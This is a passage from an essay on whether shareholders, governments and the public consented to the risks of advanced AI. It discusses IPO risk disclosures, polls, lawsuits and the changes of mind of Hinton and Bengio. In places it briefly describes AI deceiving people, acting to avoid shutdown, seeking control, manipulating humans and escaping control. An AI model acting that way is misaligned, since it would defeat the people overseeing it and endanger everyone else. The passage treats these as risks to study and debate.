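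By contrast, the roughly thirty pages of business risk factors in SpaceX's filing don't mention extinction or people losing control of AI. "AI deception" appears once, in a list of legal problems that also includes bias and deepfakes. SpaceX uses the phrase "loss of control" when discussing rockets flying over populated land. It warns that governments might restrict AI if people *perceive* it as disruptive to society. Its main worry about the technology is that it might not become powerful or useful enough to justify the cost, since nobody knows how long adding more computing power will keep improving the models.

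Yet Musk, who controls SpaceX, had by then been warning about AI for more than a decade, and in 2024 he put the chance that it would end humanity at 10% or 20%. Investors could hardly have missed this, so SpaceX's omission of the danger from the document they were supposed to rely on doesn't show that they were ignorant of it. In June 2026 one group of shareholders did complain to the regulator that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI, but the example Bloomberg Government gives is the departure of xAI's co-founders.

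It is hard to tell how seriously buyers of either company's shares took the danger. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, which experienced investors are used to skimming. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), analyst Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing. Sutskever and Brockman had admitted in 2017 that they negotiated over OpenAI as though AGI would never exist. Some of Anthropic's new shareholders may likewise have known about the warning without acting on it. They still bought the shares after a clear warning, so they accepted whatever risk they believed was there.

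### Investors who reject the fear

Some investors don't believe that AI poses an existential risk. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Sutskever's later company, Safe Superintelligence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he described as a campaign to demoralise society and turn it against technology. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, so more people would die if it were slowed down. He wrote that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder".

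Andreessen says little in the manifesto about why he thinks the danger isn't real. He had given his reasons four months earlier in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no more reason to kill anyone than a toaster does. In his view, living things have motives because evolution shaped them to struggle for survival, and AI has no such history. He also thought that some of the people warning about AI would profit from regulation that kept out competitors.

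His first argument resembles Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener and has the same weakness, because a machine with a badly chosen goal can do harm without a will of its own. His second argument may be true of some companies, but a warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits from it. His argument about the harm of delay is stronger. If AI would save many lives and the danger is negligible, slowing it down would be a terrible mistake. The disagreement is almost entirely about the size of the danger, and the manifesto gives readers no way to estimate it.

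If Andreessen means what he writes, he doesn't think AI poses a risk of extinction, so he hasn't accepted one. He may still be answerable if he is wrong, especially as he has tried to influence the rules everybody else lives under. In August 2025 his firm, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges, to support candidates who favour light national regulation and oppose a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

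Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", but he also said that if they could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and sells chips to most of its competitors.

### What a shareholder can lose

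Suppose a woman buys a stake in an AI company. There is a 30% chance that it returns ten times her money, a 60% chance that it returns nothing, and a 10% chance that the company's AI causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Her expected return is:

0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 3

On average, the investor gets back three times her stake, and she can't lose more money than she put in. Her neighbour faces the same 10% chance of being killed but has no claim on the profits.

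If the same company instead killed everyone whenever it failed to make money, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 70%, but the expected return would still be three times the stake. A calculation of returns treats bankruptcy and extinction the same, because both count as zero. thezvi makes a similar point in a joke about whether to buy Anthropic's shares or its bonds, which "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

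A catastrophe would kill the investor too, and she may care about that more than about her money. But a single stake rarely decides whether a company succeeds. If hers raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, the added danger to her is about the same as driving a couple of hundred miles, and many people would run that risk for a likely fortune. Across eight billion people, the same increase amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so she could weigh her own danger sensibly and still impose a very large one on others.

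The neighbour might gain too, since a successful company could produce cheap medicines or make everyone richer. Large enough benefits might justify imposing the risk. But showing that they do would require comparing what everybody stands to gain and lose, and the investor's returns are only a small part of that comparison.

Telling the investor about the danger does not help the neighbour. A prospectus is like the heart patient's consent form. An investor who reads it and buys has accepted the risk to her money and to herself, and could hardly complain later that nobody warned her. The neighbour has agreed to nothing and can't back out by selling shares. Even a perfectly honest prospectus that gave probabilities would show only what its buyers accepted. It may not show that for all of them, because someone whose pension fund tracks a stock market index can end up owning shares in an AI company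 without deciding to.

### Governments after Bletchley

Governments have a better claim than shareholders to accept risks on other people's behalf, and they do so whenever they license a nuclear power station or set a speed limit. By the end of 2023, many of them also knew about the danger. On 1 November that year, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories, who included the United States, China, Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates, agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intent, and resolved to work together to understand the risks, but did not commit themselves to any limit on development.

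Within fifteen months, governments had changed their emphasis. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to share safety test results for the most powerful models with the government. The next day he and Altman announced Stargate at the White House, a plan for private companies to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Britain, which had put £100 million into a safety taskforce in 2023, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

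This apparent reversal often followed a change of government. Joe Biden's administration signed the declaration at Bletchley, and Donald Trump's did not feel bound by it. Britain also had a new government. The United Arab Emirates and the European Union are clearer cases, because their leaders had not changed. The same Emirati rulers signed the declaration and then invested in OpenAI and xAI through MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Ursula von der Leyen attended the Bletchley summit as president of the European Commission, and announced the €200 billion plan herself. In her defence, the Union has also passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. If the law works, it would be roughly a responsible way to accept a risk.

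In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the American government acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work, and it recommended research on controlling them. The same month the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted AI mainly for an advantage over other countries, and fell out with Anthropic when the company refused to allow some offensive uses of its models. By June 2026 the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and was promising its forces "true decision superiority", according to Fortune (2026). That month the government placed export controls on Anthropic's models, then lifted them for two models within weeks.

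When AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump described their fears as "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Tom's Hardware. If he believed this, then like Andreessen he had not knowingly accepted a risk of extinction. But a president has a much stronger duty than a private investor to find out whether the risk is real. Trump had the advice of government scientists, and his own officials had written that nobody properly understood the technology.

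That autumn, the British politician Darren Jones wrote to the United Nations and others asking for a treaty on superintelligence. He noted that people disagreed about whether the warnings were about the end of humanity or were "marketing hype" ahead of share sales, and argued that governments had to act either way. Britain could not rely on seeing the most powerful models before their release. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the Financial Times had reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

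Even a well-informed government can accept risks only for the people it represents. Most of the world's countries did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and most have no advanced AI company to regulate, tax or stop. If the United States decides that a chance of catastrophe is worth taking, it also makes that decision for people in countries such as Bolivia and Bangladesh.

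## Did the public ever ask for superintelligence?

Shareholders chose to invest in AI companies and governments chose to support them, but everyone else would bear the same risk. More than a billion people now use AI, which defenders of the industry could cite as evidence that it is only giving people what they want. But people can like computers, use AI products and support AI research without wanting superintelligence. A man may enjoy his phone, ask a chatbot for recipes and hope that AI will cure his father's Parkinson's disease without ever having thought about a machine far more capable than any human. For most of the history of computing, pollsters did not ask the public about such a machine.

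### From computers to thinking machines

Robert Lee surveyed American attitudes to computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* summarises the two views he found as "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines". A person could hold both. The second sounds like an early view of AI, but people can be awed by a machine without wanting a more powerful one.

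People also had doubts about computers long before chatbots. In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), published by the magazine Creative Computing, more than a third of respondents felt that computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. Australians surveyed about a decade after Lee's study appeared were uneasy about how much control computers might have over their lives.

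In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) used newspaper coverage as a substitute for opinion polls. They collected more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI and robots that The New York Times printed since 1986, and paid three people to rate each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The fear of losing control of AI came up only 231 times, but the share of AI articles that mentioned it had more than tripled since the 1980s.

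Readers of the newspaper therefore saw mostly optimistic coverage of AI. This is weak evidence of what they wanted, because journalists chose the stories. Most of the hopes that Fast and Horvitz looked for were also modest, such as better health care, teaching and transport. An optimistic article about driverless cars counted as optimistic about AI, whatever its author or readers would have thought of superintelligence.

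In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the research centre GovAI, asked 2,000 American adults about something closer to AGI. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that when the same survey asked about developing AI in general, 41% were in favour and 22% against. Support therefore exceeded opposition by 19 points for AI in general, but by only four for high-level machine intelligence.

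Respondents were also more pessimistic about the results than their support suggests. About a third expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. Only 5% thought it would be extremely good. Fewer than a third of Americans said they favoured anything like the human-level AI that OpenAI's founders had set out to build for everyone's benefit three years earlier. Dafoe told MIT Technology Review that there was no consensus in favour of developing advanced AI, and people might come to see the work as illegitimate.

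### Asking about superintelligence directly

The Future of Life Institute, the charity that Tallinn co-founded, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

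The 64% combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only once it was safe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results from Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, shows that another 16% were content for companies to go ahead as a normal business or faster. Half of the respondents would therefore accept superintelligence on some terms. Very few of them wanted it on the terms they expected, since people most often predicted that companies would build it with minimal safeguards.

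The poll may overstate the opposition. The institute had an interest in the result, since it released the poll alongside a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents read that many researchers thought AI might go from expert to superhuman level within months or weeks. An option that requires a technology to be safe first is also hard to reject, especially when nobody mentions the possible downsides of waiting.

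However, the respondents also read about enormous possible benefits, and two-thirds thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Almost the same share thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. These views are consistent. The respondents wanted the benefits without the danger, and most wanted proof of safety before they agreed to building it.

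Bryson Gillette also reports that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. It tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 72% of the high scorers opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But the test covered whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of danger. People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were unusually supportive of unrestricted development, with 46% in favour.

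Other pollsters have found support for a pause, though how much depends on how they ask. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% support among 1,509 adults polled in the summer of 2025. The question began by saying that "some experts" had proposed a pause and did not mention experts who disagreed. In September 2026, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults, and 48% wanted to pause AI development while 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

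Polls from 2023 show most clearly how the sponsor and the wording affect the results. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, found that 72% of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. When the polling firm Public First gave people the option of continuing at about the same pace, 39% chose it and 33% wanted to slow down, according to AI Impacts. Even then, only 11% wanted to go faster.

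### Too fast, and how frightening?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share saying too fast, 63%, and only 2% saying too slow. Since another 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, the majority for "too fast" doesn't seem to come from undecided people forced to pick a side.

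But these questions were about AI as a whole. Someone who says it is moving too fast may be thinking of schoolwork or jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was losing his work to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where the technology would end up.

Most Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it altogether, according to a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Those two wishes conflict unless China slows down too. Altman's reasoning in 2015 was similar, except that he was worried about Google rather than China.

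Americans' general feelings about AI are more negative than positive, whichever reputable pollster asks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

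Roser found that the size of the negative majority depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Pew offered one to its 3,488 respondents, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. An Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults offered no middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good. A campaigner could therefore accurately report that fewer than one in ten Americans are enthusiastic about AI, and a company that more than four in ten think it is good for society.

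Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary even more. All of these come from American polls:

- **73%** were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- **41%** were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race, according to YouGov.
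- **33%** said there was a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, in the Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes in detail.
- **27%** of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

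Most people quote Quinnipiac's figure, but its question is the easiest to agree with. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The lower figures are better estimates of how many people think extinction is a serious prospect. Even so, a quarter to a third of a country is a large share to believe that an industry may well cause human extinction.

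Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Nearly half wanted them to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

Almost all of these polls are American. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In earlier years, Ipsos had asked about products and services that use AI, not about superintelligence. Its online samples in poorer countries also tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. The excitement is probably real, but it doesn't show that people in Indonesia or Peru want anyone to build superintelligence.

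Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that the pollster Gallup found a similar pattern. People in rich countries where daily AI use is common tended to be more afraid of what AI would do, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

### Have a billion users endorsed it?

There is a reasonable argument that people's behavior is a better guide to what they want than their answers to surveys. People complain to pollsters about cars, supermarkets and social media but keep using them. More than a billion people have chosen to spend time using AI, and many of them pay for it.

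It is a good argument about the products. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, found that chatbot use rose while opinions leaned negative. According to AInauten, a technology newsletter, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, but only 16% expected AI to be good for society. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. Some people evidently like what AI does for them but dislike its effect on others.

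Heavy users of AI view it somewhat more favorably than other people do. In an early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 23% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 11% of people who did not use it. But a larger share of heavy users, 34%, expected a negative effect.

Using a product can also be perfectly sensible for someone who would vote to ban it. Suppose a subscription to a chatbot is worth $200 a year more to a woman than she pays for it. Suppose too that, by helping to pay for more powerful AI, it raises the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. If she values her own life at $10 million, the added danger costs her a thousandth of a cent:

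$10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = $0.00001

She would be foolish not to subscribe. But if a billion people reason in the same way, together they raise the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, which costs each of them $10,000:

$10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10,000

Each person gains $200 and loses $10,000, so they would all be better off if nobody could subscribe, even though each of them was right to do so. These figures are invented, and if the true risk is much smaller, the users may be better off as a group too. But they would subscribe in either case, so we can't infer from the number of subscriptions whether they think the risk is worth taking.

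A subscriber does not agree to whatever the company builds next, just as a person who buys a family car does not endorse the manufacturer's plans for a tank. Even if using a product did count as consent, it would cover only the people who used it. About seven billion people don't use AI at all, yet they would die in a catastrophe along with the subscribers.

### What would count as consent?

Requiring everybody to agree would be unreasonable, because one person could then veto a vaccine programme or a railway, and no society could do anything that carried a risk. Societies usually let an elected government decide instead, after a public argument in which people can learn roughly what the danger is, and with some chance of changing course later. Advanced AI has gone through parts of this process. Governments have held summits and passed some laws, and companies have published warnings, but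 no country has held a national vote on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

Defenders of AI can reply that delaying it requires consent too. Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would let people die whom it could have saved, and nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to wait. This argument deserves an answer because the public cares about cures. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that in Annenberg's survey of early 2026, medical research was the only use of AI on which optimism clearly outweighed concern, with 57% expecting a good effect.

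Regulators make people wait for new drugs, and voters mostly accept this because an untested drug may kill more people than it saves, though a patient who dies waiting has a real complaint. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about three-quarters of respondents wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. They seem to have accepted some delay in return for safety, but the pollsters did not ask whether they would accept a delay of ten years.

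### Lepore's artificial state

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, argues that the public never chose this course. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, describes a new kind of government in which private companies' machines take over the work of a democratic state. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she defines the artificial state as one in which people "do not consent to be governed". In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she asks who is "clamoring to be replaced by machines".

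Lepore told Michel Martin, in an interview NSPR published as *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, that most of this happened by accident. Pollsters, for example, switched from knocking on doors to telephoning because it was quicker, and this did no harm. She thinks the change came in the twenty-first century, when the heads of technology companies began to see themselves as above the nation-state. By then, she argues, they could see at least some of the damage and went on anyway. In this report's terms, that means they accepted the risk, at least the risk to democracy.

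Martin objected that nobody has to use these systems. Lepore agreed, but pointed to the growing backlash and said that more than 70% of Americans opposed data centres or did not think AI would bring anything good to their lives. That is too strong, since half the people in the Ipsos poll said AI was good for them personally. She was more convincing when she added that the whole economy had been reorganised around AI despite people's discomfort. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot still has to live in an economy that her employer, bank and electricity company have rebuilt around AI.

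A harder objection is that the public hardly ever chooses a technology in advance. Nobody voted for the car or the internet. People used them, complained, and later got speed limits and privacy laws, and most would now say they are glad to have the car. If this counts as consent, the public may yet consent to AI. But consenting afterwards works only when a society survives its early mistakes and can learn from them. That is a fair assumption about traffic and probably about most uses of AI, but a poor one about a superintelligence that might escape human control.

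Lepore's own fears are mostly about corporate power. She follows the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that stories about ruthless machines are really about corporations and sees no reason why actual robots would behave that way. Her argument about consent would hold even if extinction were impossible, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still leave its owners ruling everyone else. Some investors had feared this too and responded by setting up more companies, but Lepore would rather citizens took back the decisions.

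She also criticises citizens, arguing that they are complicit because they post about politics instead of voting and talking to their neighbours. But even if they neglected to stop superintelligence, that doesn't mean they asked for it.

### In court and at the polls

On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

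Musk's case against OpenAI concerned a charity's assets, whereas this one concerns the danger of AI itself. It aims to make the companies answerable before any catastrophe, because afterwards would be too late. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that they foresaw the risk. But if candour makes a company easier to sue, the next company may not disclose the risks it sees. SpaceX had already left extinction out of the risk factors in its share filing.

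A few non-profits brought the suit, and a judge would decide it under laws that legislators wrote for ordinary commerce, so it is no substitute for the public's consent or refusal. If the non-profits won, they would stop something that most Americans say they want to slow down, but perhaps not stop.

Elections are better evidence of what the public wants. The strongest evidence that American voters accepted the race for advanced AI is that in 2024 they elected Trump, whose platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which he did. But voters had to choose a whole platform, and someone who voted for him to lower prices did not necessarily want faster AI. By October 2026, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

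Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly while pro-safety groups did well. Andreessen and Brockman had helped put tens of millions of dollars into the campaign (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026), so the industry's poor results were not due to a lack of money.

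Lepore sees the fights over data centres as real democratic deliberation, and voters in several places threw out officials who had approved the centres. But in a Quinnipiac poll in March, people who opposed a data centre near their homes mainly cited electricity costs, water and noise. Neither opposing a data centre nor using a chatbot shows whether someone wants superintelligence.

Voters who fear extinction from AI do not necessarily vote on it. In Jain's poll, taken five months before the election, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it. Jain concludes in the title that they don't care, but they may have doubted that either party would do anything, or given the pollster an answer they did not fully believe.

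No candidate could have offered most of these voters a clear choice anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill in September to ban developing superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. If the new Congress voted on that bill, it would be the first time Americans' representatives had to vote for or against such a ban.

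## Did new evidence change people's minds?

Some of the scientists who now warn about AI spent most of their careers building it without much worry. One explanation is that they learned something in between, and that their earlier calm and current fear are both justified. A person can also become much more worried about AGI without learning anything new about how dangerous it is.

Suppose a researcher in 2015 thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build AGI by 2050, and a 20% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe if it existed. Her estimate of the risk is:

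0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

She then watches AI improve much faster than she expected, and raises the chance of AGI by 2050 to 80%. She still thinks AGI would be exactly as dangerous as before:

0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, or 16%

Her estimate of the risk has risen eightfold. If she had put the danger at 1% instead of 20%, her estimate would also have risen eightfold, but only from 0.1% to 0.8%. So two people can raise their estimates by the same factor in response to the same news and still disagree about whether to be afraid.

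The two estimates are partly connected. If AGI arrives in five years instead of fifty, people have less time to work out how to control it, so an earlier arrival is itself some reason to think AGI is more dangerous. If she raised the 20% to 30% for that reason, the risk would be 24%. But someone who was always sure that AGI would arrive eventually has no reason to think the total risk has grown, only that it is closer.

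The calculation also doesn't fully excuse the researcher's earlier calm. She thought there was a 2% chance of a catastrophe for everyone, and even the heart patient, who faced a 2% chance of dying, had to sign a form.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. For decades, his networks could not do anything better than a child. According to Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), Hinton thought the project might succeed a century later, after his death.

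Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began giving interviews about the danger. Most of the reasons he gave were about timing. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and no longer did. He also told people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forwards. He had been impressed, too, when he asked ChatGPT to explain a joke he had made. He had replied to an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and ChatGPT worked out that the space before "moron" was a reference to the drug OxyContin. This is also evidence that AGI is coming sooner, but a program that understands puns isn't obviously more dangerous than one that doesn't.

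Another of his reasons belongs partly under "more dangerous". Many copies of a model can run on different computers, and when one copy learns something the others can have it at once, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. In a lecture that May, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises, he contrasted digital computers with low-power hardware whose learning depends on the quirks of the particular device. Brains are more like the low-power hardware. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence was "a new and better form of intelligence", according to Fortune (2023), which suggests that machines would not stop at the human level. He had always known that people can copy software, but now a program had learned enough for the copying to matter.

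Hinton's remaining reasons were only about danger. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his argument that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon find that getting more control helps with almost any goal. Hinton also argued that a machine much cleverer than people could manipulate them into acting for it.

Hinton believed this before ChatGPT. After he spoke at the Royal Society in London in 2015, a New Yorker reporter heard him talking to Bostrom (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015). Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether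 people could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton changed his mind much more about when the dangers would arrive than about the dangers themselves. He had foreseen both misuse and loss of control at least seven years before he left Google, and he accepted those risks while they seemed likely to come after his death.

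### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, fits the explanation better. He described his change of mind in a candid August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by it than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, the next model, was better at reasoning, and as far as he could tell its makers had mostly just used more computing power and data. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now he was 90% confident it would take between 5 and 20 years. He too argued that machines would then surpass humans, since people can exchange only about 39 bits a second by speaking and computers can exchange vastly more.

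He also came to think AI was more dangerous than he had supposed. A malicious person could cheaply retrain a harmless system for a harmful purpose. A free program called AutoGPT had shown that someone could turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions on its own. And when he read more about AI safety, he found that nobody knew how to control such an agent.

That last discovery was new only to Bengio, since nobody had known how to do it in 2019 either, when he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book on the problem by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He says he understood Russell's arguments intellectually, but they did not change his belief that AI research was on a good path. The new evidence about timing seems to have made him look properly at an older argument about danger.

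He gives several psychological reasons for not looking earlier. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his work was useful. People want to think of themselves as good, and it is painful to consider that they may have contributed to something terrible, so they brush the thought aside or find a comforting argument. His own arguments were that human-level AI was far off, that society would benefit long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines that did not exist yet. He was glad that other people studied safety and carried on with his own research. Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar admission in 2017, writing that they had not seriously considered the implications of success.

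TIME reports that it took Bengio all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He says thinking about his young grandchild made the danger hard to ignore. He also says biases probably still affect his reasoning. This is a fair point, because someone who has publicly changed sides has a new reputation to protect. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry.

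The guess about dates behind his earlier calm was at least a normal one, but there had been warnings that such guesses were unreliable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that getting a machine to describe a picture would take at least twenty more years of research. A month later, Google announced a system that could do it. Russell was already telling colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon after reading the remark, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

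Bengio uses Szilard to argue that a scientist may reasonably expect AGI to be decades away and still have good reason to prepare for being wrong. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a chain reaction would work, and believed the cautious thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume it would work and take precautions.

### What other researchers think

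Reporters paid attention to Hinton and Bengio partly because they had changed their minds, so their example is a poor guide to whether their colleagues did the same. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three.

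They ask people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These answers correspond to the 20% in the calculation above because they assume the machines exist, while answers about when the machines will exist correspond to the 10%.

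| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. The average estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Public debate changed a great deal in those months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed open letters about AI. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but the newcomers held much the same opinions as the rest.

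Researchers did become less hopeful over a longer period. In 2016 the median chance they gave of an extremely good outcome was 20%, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). By 2022 it was 10%. The share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. But there is no sign that fear has grown steadily since the field was young. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. In 2016 the medians for those two outcomes were 10% and 5%. The two surveys asked different groups of people, so the comparison is rough.

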